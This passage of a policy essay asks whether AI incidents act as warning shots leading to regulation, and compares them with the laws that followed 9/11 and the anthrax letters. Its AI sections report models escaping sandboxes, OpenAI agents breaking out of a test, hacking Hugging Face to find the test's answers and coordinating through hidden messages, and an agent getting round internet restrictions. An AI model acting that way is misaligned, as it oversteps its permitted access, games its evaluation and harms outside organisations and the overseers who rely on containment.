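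Attacks on infrastructure are also unlikely to surprise people, because films and official warnings have featured them for years. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter about the growing threat of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026). To surprise people now, an attack would have to be unusually damaging or involve a much more capable AI than they expected.

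Backlash against AI-enabled cyberattacks might lead to spending on better defences, which AI companies also sell, rather than to controls on AI. Anthropic has argued that the abilities attackers misuse in its Claude models also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". That argument would be less persuasive if attacks kept succeeding despite those defences.

Bracy's account of the conference describes infrastructure as probably the "least emotive" of the three risks the panel discussed. Whitehead pointed to society's very low tolerance for harm to children. But Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute said it is hard to prove a chatbot caused such harm, because the conversations are usually private. Proving harm from social media took whistleblowers and leaked internal studies. Outrage over a child's death could lead to age limits on chatbots, which would not restrict the training of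 frontier models.

### Military use

Military AI has arrived gradually, without a sight as frightening as armed robots confronting people. In 2017, the US military began developing Maven, a system that uses AI to speed up targeting, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Vision models reportedly made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. Much of this work is secret, and none of these steps caused widespread public alarm.

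Robots have followed a similar path. Ukrainian forces have carried out assaults using only machines, some Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position with unmanned platforms alone. The press has mostly treated this as defence-industry news. Police use might provoke a stronger reaction, especially if armed robots moved against a crowd in a wealthy democracy. But drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused only regional outrage. People angry about a police robot would also probably blame the police department and the manufacturer before the companies training frontier models.

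Of these conditions, military AI is least likely to meet backlash. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and a public that sees robots destroyed instead of soldiers will want its own army to have them. A rival's dramatic success with AI might alarm defence officials, but they would be more likely to ask for a bigger AI programme than for limits on the technology.

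### Incidents before July 2026

An incident should be easiest to attribute to AI when a model acts outside its developer's control, because there is no terrorist or foreign government to blame. The incidents before the Hugging Face breach show how much it matters whether there is someone else to blame.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool for espionage. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the tool automated 80–90% of the work, and the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes front-page coverage and plenty of online commentary, with the urgency gone in less than a month. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

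Attackers then used Claude and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. They stole personal records, including tax data, voter data and, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, records of domestic violence victims. AI automated about three quarters of the attack. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that researchers said the campaign should serve as a wake-up call. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that it should have been the biggest warning shot up to that point, but that the press badly under-reported it. The details came from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up cited in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), and not from Anthropic.

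Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, came closer to the feared loss of control. During internal use, the model escaped its sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that Anthropic found out when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model. Anthropic described the escape in a 244-page technical document. Governments paid attention to Mythos mainly because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

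### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they got out, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and looked for answers to the test. No human had told them to attack anyone. Roughly 700 agents, meaning copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, took part in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

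Hugging Face detected the intrusion, called the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". The immediate harm was limited. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's own customers.

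The story stayed in the news for weeks, and members of Congress and state attorneys general demanded explanations. Two OpenAI employees described the breach at a security conference in early August, and a video of their talk spread widely. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that many viewers were most disturbed that the agents had worked together by leaving one another messages. Later that month, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

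The breach is encouraging evidence for the first premise, since it revealed a larger danger without causing a catastrophe. It is harder to say whether it came early enough, because that depends on how quickly models improve and governments act. The breach also came to light partly because OpenAI chose to disclose its models' role. Hugging Face would have known about the attack anyway, but no law required OpenAI to say that its models were responsible. Booth points out that California's and New York's reporting laws apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

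### Why this breach broke through

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the breach succeeded as a warning shot partly because laboratories with authority said it mattered. No such laboratory did the same for the Mexican attacks or for JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig described on 1 July as the first run by AI from start to finish. Few people outside specialist cybersecurity publications noticed JadePuffer.

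This explanation fits the timing. Hugging Face said on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had conducted the whole attack, and the wide coverage came after OpenAI's admission five days later. But that admission also revealed who was responsible, and it changed the story from a mysterious attack into a leading company's loss of control over its own models. Any of these could have caused the wide coverage.

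Comparing the incidents shows that publicity from a laboratory was not enough by itself:

| Incident | Did a leading laboratory publicise it? | Did it harm an outside organisation? | Did a person direct the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview's escape, April 2026 | Only in a long technical document | None reported | No |
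| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic published a dedicated report on the November campaign, but interest still faded. People could blame that attack on Chinese spies and the Mexican one on criminals. In the Hugging Face incident, the only people to blame were at OpenAI. Having an outside victim and no human attacker may therefore explain more of the attention than the laboratory's authority does.

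Focus groups test the effect of authority more directly, at least among ordinary Americans. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August an account of the Hugging Face breach replaced the warnings and had a "sizable persuasive effect". Risks that participants had dismissed as speculation now seemed plausible.

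That result is evidence that a concrete example matters more than authority. But the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, and it was looking for messages that would win support for safety rules. Laboratories may also have more authority with journalists and officials, who reacted first, than with the public.

Another possibility is that the breach made a better story. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared the incident report to a "sci-fi novel". The Engagious participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the second script itself had mentioned science fiction. Familiar films may help people grasp an event quickly. This complicates the requirement for surprise, because participants seem to have been shocked that something they knew from fiction had really happened.

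The breach was also more serious than Mythos Preview's escape or the three similar cases that Anthropic later found in its own records. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* concedes that this may partly explain why officials concentrated on OpenAI. Specialists had less reason to be surprised by the breach's severity. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, already expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity tests. One OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while".

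Finally, the earlier incidents may have strengthened the reaction to the breach. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the Dublin discussion a few weeks before the breach, said that the biggest event is not always the one that produces regulation, and that it matters "how shocks combine". There are too few cases to separate this explanation from the others. The evidence is strongest for a combination of an outside victim, no human attacker, and a company that admitted responsibility in plain language.

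### How far attention spread, and whom people blamed

Politicians and the technology industry were much more aware of the breach than the public was. Most participants in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of it, even though the second round took place three to four weeks after OpenAI's admission. The groups are too small to give a national figure, but they suggest that the volume of commentary is an unreliable measure of public attention. Under Birkland's definition, the public and policymakers should learn of a focusing event at about the same time.

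People who had heard of the incident, or had it described to them by a pollster, mostly blamed the company. YouGov asked Britons who bears the most responsibility when an AI system breaks into other organisations' computers during testing. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the breached company. On remedies, 64% supported legal liability for damage, 61% stricter government regulation of testing, and 42% independent audits before deployment.

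Blaming the developer is closer to blaming AI than blaming a foreign spy would be, but it doesn't necessarily lead to stringent controls. If the problem is a careless company, then lawsuits, fines and better-run tests seem sufficient, and most of these fall below level 3 on the stringency scale. People are more likely to consider limits on training if they think even a careful company could lose control of its models.

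Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes replies its author received after writing about the breach on the social network Bluesky. Some called it a marketing stunt, and others said that software has no intentions and so there was nothing to worry about. The column argues that a company gains little from showing customers and the police that it can't control its products. The replies don't measure general opinion, but they show that some people won't blame AI for an incident even when the company responsible admits it.

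Industry groups also used the breach to argue against restrictions. Hugging Face had investigated the attack with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the leading American models would not help with such work. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia and dozens of other companies had formed an alliance to develop open defensive tools, and many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson, because open-weight models might soon be capable of similar attacks and developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

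In September most Americans told pollsters they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was moving too fast. These polls don't show how much the breach contributed to these views, because Americans had other reasons to dislike AI, including the fear of losing their jobs.

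### Habituation

Habituation means that people react less to something that keeps happening. OpenAI said in its first statement that it expected incidents like the one at Hugging Face to become more common. Anthropic's three cases soon followed, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a way around its internet restrictions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026). Such a pause would have been extraordinary news a year earlier.

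Habituation may have begun before the Hugging Face breach. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that the attacks on Mexico's agencies got much less attention than the espionage campaign of November 2025, although the thieves took hundreds of millions of records. People who had already heard of AI-run hacking had less reason to be surprised by another case. But no laboratory publicised the Mexican attacks, which may also explain why they got less attention. People had not simply stopped caring about attacks by AI, since the Hugging Face breach later drew more attention than either earlier case.

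A steady rise in AI-assisted crime could still influence policy as an indicator, without any single dramatic event. It would be more likely to lead to security standards and police funding than a halt to frontier training, because each attack would have a human culprit. Frequent small attacks could also make a large one less shocking. It is reasonable to expect this habituation, but these examples don't establish it, because they don't show whether news coverage or public concern per incident fell during the autumn.

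## The laws passed after 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were one of the most favourable tests of the argument's third premise, that attention becomes binding law. Al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, millions watched the towers fall on live television, and hardly anyone in Washington doubted that the government had to respond. If Congress had been slow or timid, there would be little reason to expect stringent controls on AI after a smaller shock.

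### How fast Congress acted

Congress passed four major laws in the fifteen months after the attacks.

| Law | Votes | Time since the attacks | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | Senate 98–0, House 420–1 (14 September 2001) | 3 days to passage | Let the president use force against those behind the attacks and anyone who harboured them |
| USA PATRIOT Act | House 357–66 (24 October), Senate 98–1 (25 October) | 45 days to signature | Widened powers of surveillance, search and financial investigation |
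| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Senate 100–0 on its first version (11 October), House 410–9 on the final one (16 November) | 69 days to signature | Replaced most private airport screeners with federal employees |
| Homeland Security Act | House 295–132 on its first version (July 2002), Senate 90–9 (November 2002) | 440 days to signature | Merged 22 agencies into one department |

Wong (2005), in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, describes an even quicker start. On 13 September the Senate attached a surveillance measure to a budget bill after about 30 minutes of debate. Only Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, objected, mainly because he wanted time to read the measure. Wong counts just two hearings on the proposals that became the PATRIOT Act. The House and Senate also skipped the conference in which they normally reconcile their bills.

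The size of the 11 September attacks probably mattered. After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people, Congress took a year to pass an anti-terrorism law, and during that time the Senate voted down broader emergency wiretap powers.

Even after the attacks, measures that threatened domestic interests took longer to pass. House Republican leaders wanted private companies to keep screening passengers, and the House rejected the Senate's plan to make the screeners federal employees by four votes before accepting most of it two weeks later. The White House opposed a new homeland security department until June 2002, and senators then spent months arguing over its employees' union rights.

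### What was old and what was new in the PATRIOT Act

Leahy negotiated much of the PATRIOT Act. Before the final vote, he gave the Senate a long account of where its provisions came from, which was printed in the Congressional Record as *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). He had an interest in showing that he had improved the bill, but he named earlier bills and votes that anyone could check. The table combines his account with those of other participants.

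| Provision | Before the attacks | In the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of domestic terrorism | The Senate set aside a similar definition in 1995, together with the emergency wiretaps | Adopted |
| Nationwide orders to trace phone and internet connections | Leahy proposed them in 2000 with a larger role for judges | Adopted without the larger role |
| Passing wiretap information to intelligence agencies | The Senate passed a limited version in 2000 and the House ignored it | Adopted in a much broader form |
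| Treasury powers against foreign banks and countries | A House committee approved them 33–1 in 2000, but they never reached the floor | Adopted |
| Secret searches, with notice to the owner afterwards | Two appeals courts had allowed them within limits | Written into federal law for all kinds of crime |
| Foreign-intelligence wiretaps when intelligence is only "a significant purpose" | The law required intelligence to be "the purpose" | Adopted, as a compromise suggested at a hearing on 25 September |

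The Act also included many smaller items that already existed as bills, such as changes to victims' compensation and a biological weapons offence that Senator Joe Biden had proposed.

*The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005) is partly right in repeating the common description of the Act as a collection of extreme proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. But the committee that approved the money-laundering powers did so almost unanimously, and Leahy had long supported updating the tracing rules for the internet. He warned most strongly about a largely new authority to pass "foreign intelligence" from any criminal investigation to a long list of federal agencies.

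Some of the newest powers got the least attention. Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, discussed one in a 2007 Frontline interview, *Peter Swire*. Before the Act, the FBI could use a national security letter, a demand issued without a judge, to get one suspect's records. A small change of wording let it ask for a whole database, and Swire said Congress hardly debated the change.

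Some of the reversals may have had causes other than the attacks. Republicans had opposed wider surveillance in 1995 and 2000, when a Democratic president would have used it, but they supported it under a Republican one. John Ashcroft voted against the emergency wiretaps as a senator and asked for far more as attorney general. The money-laundering bill's prospects had also improved before September. According to American Banker's *Laundering Measures Suddenly a Priority*, Senator Phil Gramm lost the chairmanship of the banking committee in June 2001, when Democrats took control of the Senate, and his successor was much more sympathetic to the bill.

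### Who held the proposals

The PATRIOT Act is a good example of Kingdon's claim that a proposal generally has to exist before an issue gets attention, because nobody could have written most of the Act from scratch in six weeks. The episode also shows that people who prepare a proposal may lose control of it.

In 2000 Swire chaired a White House group that drafted new surveillance powers together with new privacy protections. Congress rejected the package because it allowed too much surveillance. After the attacks, Swire says, the PATRIOT Act included the surveillance powers, "doubled or tripled" them, and left out the protections. On 30 September 2001 the administration also agreed with Leahy to let judges oversee the sharing of wiretap and grand jury information, but it withdrew within two days. An AI proposal that pairs government access to models with limits on how officials use that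 access could likewise be enacted without the limits.

The Justice Department had a great advantage because it wrote the text from which everyone else worked. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act* says that the law grew out of the department's draft, to which Congress made substantial changes and additions. Wong calls the Act entirely the administration's creation, imposed on Congress, but this seems too strong, because Congress added the money-laundering title and an expiry date, trimmed the list of terrorism offences, and dropped a change to prosecutors' ethics rules that the department had wanted for years. Still, legislators were mostly editing the executive's requests under a deadline, and few had time to ask whether the powers requested would have prevented the attacks.

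The money-laundering powers are the best example of outsiders succeeding. Representative John LaFalce, a New York Democrat, had written the bill that passed committee 33–1. He told the House Financial Services Committee's *Terrorist Financing* (2002) hearing that the Republican leadership never scheduled it for a vote. He had reintroduced it early in 2001, and on 18 September he and Senator John Kerry wrote to President Bush to press for it, according to CU Times' *LaFalce, Kerry Write White House on Money Laundering Bill* (2001). In the Senate, Carl Levin could draw on three years of investigations into how criminals used American banks. These sponsors had a text, evidence and allies in both parties, but lacked the consent of the people who controlled the calendar, and the attacks made it very hard for those people to keep refusing.

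### The 9/11 Commission

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act before anyone had properly investigated the attacks. It did not create the 9/11 Commission, an independent bipartisan inquiry, until November 2002, and the commission reported in July 2004. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should have investigated first, because the official inquiries blamed poor analysis, management and information-sharing rather than a shortage of surveillance. This criticism applies more strongly to the Act's powers to collect information than to its provisions on sharing it. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, told LaFalce's committee that the sharing provisions had allowed exchanges with intelligence agencies that the law previously forbade.

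The commission created a second policy window almost three years after the attacks. Its recommendations led to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which established a director of national intelligence to oversee the separate agencies. Much of the groundwork had already been done. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, recalls that the Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force in April 2002 and within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began to adopt the plan, the commission incorporated it, and Congress later made it law.

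Baird wants Congress to set up a similar commission on AI, with a first report due in six months. She is describing her own organisation's success, so others might give the organisation less credit. Still, the dates support her point that a detailed plan can be useful well after the first laws pass. Legislators can also use a commission to postpone a decision. The 2004 law reorganised the government rather than restricting any industry.

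### Which powers lasted

A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to PBS (2001), one House version of the PATRIOT Act would have ended some powers in 2003. The administration wanted no expiry date, and under the final law most of the new intelligence surveillance powers would expire on 31 December 2005. The clause did not cover secret searches, and in the last two weeks of bargaining negotiators also exempted tracing orders in criminal cases.

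Support for the Patriot Act had weakened by 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience* reports that the House voted overwhelmingly in July to undo part of the Act, and that the Justice Department seemed to be retreating from a plan to extend its powers. The vote, which concerned secret searches, changed nothing because the Senate never agreed and the power had no expiry date. Opponents needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president to remove it, so its defenders could keep it with the support of any one of them.

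The first renewal, which Bush signed in March 2006 after two short extensions, made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent. The House and Senate bills had already agreed on making most of the temporary powers permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act* (2005) shows. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* says that the debate took place in "virtually complete darkness", since the administration gave almost no details of how it had used the powers. A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators judge a law on its record, which they can't do if officials keep the record secret.

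The remaining powers lasted much longer than Congress had planned. One of them, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records for intelligence investigations. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used it to collect the phone records of most Americans in bulk. Two years later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which stopped the government from holding those records in bulk. The phone companies kept them instead, and agencies could search them with a court's approval. Eddington, a critic of the surveillance laws, argues that the act did not end the programme at all. The act did narrow the programme, but it also renewed section 215 until the end of 2019.

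Congress then extended section 215 and two other powers to March 2020, when they lapsed. The House had passed a renewal bill a few days earlier, but the Senate did not pass it in time. Congressional Dish (2021), a podcast, lists a news report that the House left Washington later that month without voting to extend the expired powers. The Senate passed an amended version of the bill in May, but President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his campaign, threatened a veto, and the House gave up. The powers had lasted more than eighteen years, and they ended because of a dispute over a different use of surveillance. The FBI could still use them in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

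Most of the rest is still in place. The Transportation Security Administration still screens passengers, and the Department of Homeland Security is one of the largest government departments. Presidents used the 2001 authorisation of force for two decades, including against the Islamic State, which did not exist when Congress passed it. For banks, the changes "appear permanent", according to ACAMS's *Counterterrorist Financing Still a Work in Progress 20 Years After 9/11* (2021), even though terrorist financing had become a lower priority. The changes survived even though staff of the 9/11 Commission concluded that rules for reporting suspicious transactions, which work against money laundering, are less useful against terrorist financing. The staff also found that the hijackers' banking had given no clue to their purpose.

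These measures lasted partly because each had an agency that used it and wanted to keep it. By contrast, Congress passed the federal ban on assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year sunset clause, a well-organised lobby opposed it, and it expired in 2004. A sunset clause on a limit for AI training would probably leave the limit's supporters in the same weak position, since the companies would only have to block its renewal.

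The government's response also went beyond these statutes. A Brookings review of congressional debates (2016) calls the PATRIOT Act "relatively balanced and cautious" and argues that Congress then largely stopped supervising surveillance. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency wiretapped Americans' international communications without the warrants that the law required, as the *New York Times* revealed in December 2005. The executive branch also detained hundreds of people, mostly immigrants, in the months after the attacks. The Cato Institute's *The Patriot Act* lists these detentions among the measures that people wrongly attribute to the Act.

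### The Iraq War and the use of a crisis for an existing aim

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the most drastic policy that followed the attacks, although Iraq had no part in them. *Lessons from the Iraq War about AI policy* (Buck, 2025) draws a parallel with AI. Its author, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and says he is not an expert on the war.

In Shlegeris's account, several groups with different views on foreign policy competed within the Bush administration before the attacks. One of them, linked to a think tank called the Project for the New American Century, had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein since the 1990s. Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy and paid the subject little attention. The attacks didn't implicate Iraq, but they seemed to confirm this group's general view that hostile states were dangerous and that America should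 use its power against them. The group became dominant, and the public came to support a war it had not been demanding. Shlegeris infers that an AI disaster could likewise lead to policies that look extreme and do not directly address what happened. For example, a terrorist attack carried out with AI might empower people whose main worry is that AI systems will escape human control. He adds that those people might choose bad policies or carry them out terribly.

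Historians disagree about how much of the war this explains. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq? (2023)* divides them into a "security school", which thinks the administration mainly feared that Iraq would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction, and a "hegemony school", which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Shlegeris's account draws on both. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journalist Peter Bergen gives evidence that the fear was real. The anthrax letters of October 2001 seemed to show that terrorists already had such weapons, and Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a biohazard suit. But Bergen also reports that officials such as Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, were already preoccupied with Iraq before 11 September and pushed to attack it immediately afterwards.

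Removing Saddam Hussein was also a less marginal aim than the word "faction" suggests. A law that Congress passed and President Clinton signed in 1998 had made it official American policy. Nobody was pursuing that goal with much energy before the attacks turned it into a war. The attacks had a similar effect on the money-laundering bill, though the war had far worse results. Bergen puts the deaths at some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, and no stockpiles of the feared weapons turned up.

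The position of the war's supporters is probably the most important detail for people who hope to use an AI incident. Cheney and Rumsfeld ran much of the government, controlled access to secret intelligence, and had a president who was willing to listen, so they did not have to persuade the government from outside. Congress authorised the war in October 2002 by 296–133 in the House and 77–23 in the Senate. Gershkoff and Kushner note that the press deferred to officials' framing of events. After an AI incident, the best-placed group might equally be one that wants more military AI or more surveillance of users.

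### How far the comparison with AI holds

The attacks came from a foreign enemy, and most of the new burdens fell on groups with little political influence, such as immigrants, foreign banks and Americans who would never learn that an agency had collected their records. The surveillance laws also gave the executive branch powers it wanted. But limits on frontier AI would restrain some of the country's largest companies, and a president who regarded those companies as a national asset might not want that power.

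Domestic industries did fairly well in the laws passed after the attacks. Within two weeks Congress had given the airlines $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. According to the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, the Homeland Security Act exempted information that companies volunteered about weaknesses in critical infrastructure from disclosure under freedom of information law.

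Banks are the main exception, because the PATRIOT Act imposed real duties on them. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Poised to OK Money Laundering Bill* describes the industry as powerful in Congress, and some people expected it to fight the bill behind the scenes. But the bankers' association had decided that some law would pass, and its senior counsel said, "We're fine." An event can therefore weaken a strong lobby's resistance. However, the rules made banks check customers and refuse certain foreign accounts, and did not stop them from lending or taking deposits. A cap on training compute, by contrast, would restrict what AI developers regard as the core of their business.

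Chemical plants are a closer comparison. After the attacks, experts warned that terrorists could release toxic gas from plants near large cities. Within two months, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill that would have required companies to reduce the danger, in some cases by switching to safer chemicals. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The chemical industry then lobbied against it, several senators withdrew their support, and it never reached a vote in the full Senate. Congress did not give the government authority over security at these plants until 2006. The 2006 law was weaker than Corzine's bill and barred officials from requiring any particular security measure. Congress let that authority expire in July 2023.

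## The controls on pathogens that followed the anthrax letters

Congress was much stricter with laboratories that kept dangerous germs than with chemical plants. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Within nine months, Congress had passed a law under which a laboratory needed the government's permission to keep anthrax at all. The letters are therefore a good test of the argument's fourth premise, that the law restricts the dangerous activity itself. The new law did restrict the material that had killed people, but in the following years the government also paid for many more laboratories to work with it.

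### The letters and the disruption they caused

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least five envelopes, sent in September and October 2001 to news organisations in New York and Florida and to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, who probably caught anthrax from mail that had touched one of the letters. About 10,000 other people took antibiotics as a precaution.

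Staff of Daschle, the Senate majority leader, opened the letter sent to him on 15 October, eleven days before President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act. Investigators found anthrax in seven of the 26 buildings they tested on Capitol Hill. Spores also contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms. The Postal Service closed a large sorting centre in Washington for more than two years and another in New Jersey for almost three and a half.

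The letters closely fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and rare, and the public and officials learned of them at the same time. They killed far fewer people than the attacks of 11 September, but the people they threatened included legislators and journalists, who have more influence than most victims over what the country pays attention to. Nobody disputed that anthrax was involved, whereas AI's part in a pandemic could be very hard to prove.

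### How the controls developed

The controls began with an earlier scare, which Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*. In May 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a collection that supplies laboratories. Harris had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he called to complain about slow delivery, and police found the unopened vials in his car. No law prohibited him from having them, so he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud.

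Morse, an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that worked out a remedy. Its plan went before a Senate hearing in March 1996 and became law seven weeks later, as part of the anti-terrorism act that Congress had been working on since the Oklahoma City bombing. The CDC drew up a list of 42 "select agents", germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. From April 1997, laboratories had to register and meet safety standards if they sent or received one of these agents, but not if they only kept existing stock.

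The letters exposed this gap. When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, the CDC could list only those that had sent or received it since April 1997. The PATRIOT Act left the gap open but made possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose a crime, with up to ten years in prison. It also barred certain people from possessing select agents, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, users of illegal drugs, people who had been committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries the United States considered sponsors of terrorism.

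The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 extended registration to every laboratory that possessed or used a select agent. The FBI had to check each person who needed access against criminal, immigration and security databases. Laboratories had to write security and emergency plans and report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, and officials could refuse, suspend or revoke a registration. Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, and the final rules took effect in April 2005.

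The table places each step on the stringency scale based on a hypothetical equivalent rule for AI. A model's "weights" are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Law | Nearest equivalent for AI | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 anti-terrorism act | Developers must register and meet safety standards before sending a frontier model's weights to another organisation | About 2 |
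| PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Certain people may not possess a frontier model's weights, and nobody may possess them for a harmful purpose | 3, but only for the people and purposes it bans |
| Bioterrorism Act, 2002 | Nobody may hold a frontier model, or the chips to train one, without a registration that officials can revoke | 3 if a pathogen is like a model, 4 if it is like chips |

The 2002 law was a stringent control on either reading, but it did not cap the number of laboratories or the amount of work they could do. Congress had told the CDC in 1996 to keep the agents available for legitimate research, so the rules were meant to separate legitimate users from others, not to reduce research.

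The existing programme probably made the 2002 law easier to write. The CDC already had a list, a registration system and some experience of running both, so Congress could extend the rules from transfers to possession. This fits the pattern that Peters and Hogwood's counts suggested, in which later reformers build on a modest institution. The programme has also lasted. Officials added the SARS virus to the list in 2013, and *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* discusses better ways of choosing what belongs on it.

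Other countries reacted differently to the anthrax letters. Germany passed no new biosecurity law. It treated bioterrorism mainly as a public health problem and relied on its existing safety rules, which since 1900 had required scientists to hold a state licence for dangerous pathogens. France introduced some of the world's strictest rules and backed them with judicial sanctions, according to *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*.

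### The growth of biodefence

While Congress was tightening access to pathogens, it was also paying for much more research on them. In *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*, Anthony Fauci, who ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), put biodefence spending at between $50 million and $75 million in 2000 and 2001. The president's budget for 2003 proposed $1.7 billion, more than twenty times as much. Fauci (2002) pointed out in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* that this would give the institute the largest single increase in NIH history. CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending* reports that the NIH proposal included $521 million for security and facilities and $250 million for anthrax vaccine.

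In 2004 Congress enacted Project BioShield, which set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had little commercial market. By mid-2007 the government had spent or allocated over $40 billion on biological weapons threats since the attacks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). Not all of this money paid for work with dangerous pathogens. Sell and Watson (2013) calculate that 88% of the $6.69 billion civilian biodefence budget for 2014 was for programmes that also had other goals, such as general public health.

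The new research required more laboratory space. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs use four levels of containment. Level 3 covers most work on anthrax that could put spores into the air, and level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola. Miller reports in *US Government Launches Biolab Building Spree* that Congress approved up to $500 million for new NIH containment space and that other agencies hoped for another $1.2 billion.

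The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tracked the results. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives these figures for the CDC's part of the select agent programme:

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories at those organisations | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved for access to select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
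| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Annual budget, including import permits | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories per inspector therefore rose from about 17 to 49. Seven level 4 laboratories were operating by June 2009, and GAO expected 13 once those planned or under construction opened. In 2007, GAO had counted 15, including planned ones, compared with five before the attacks.

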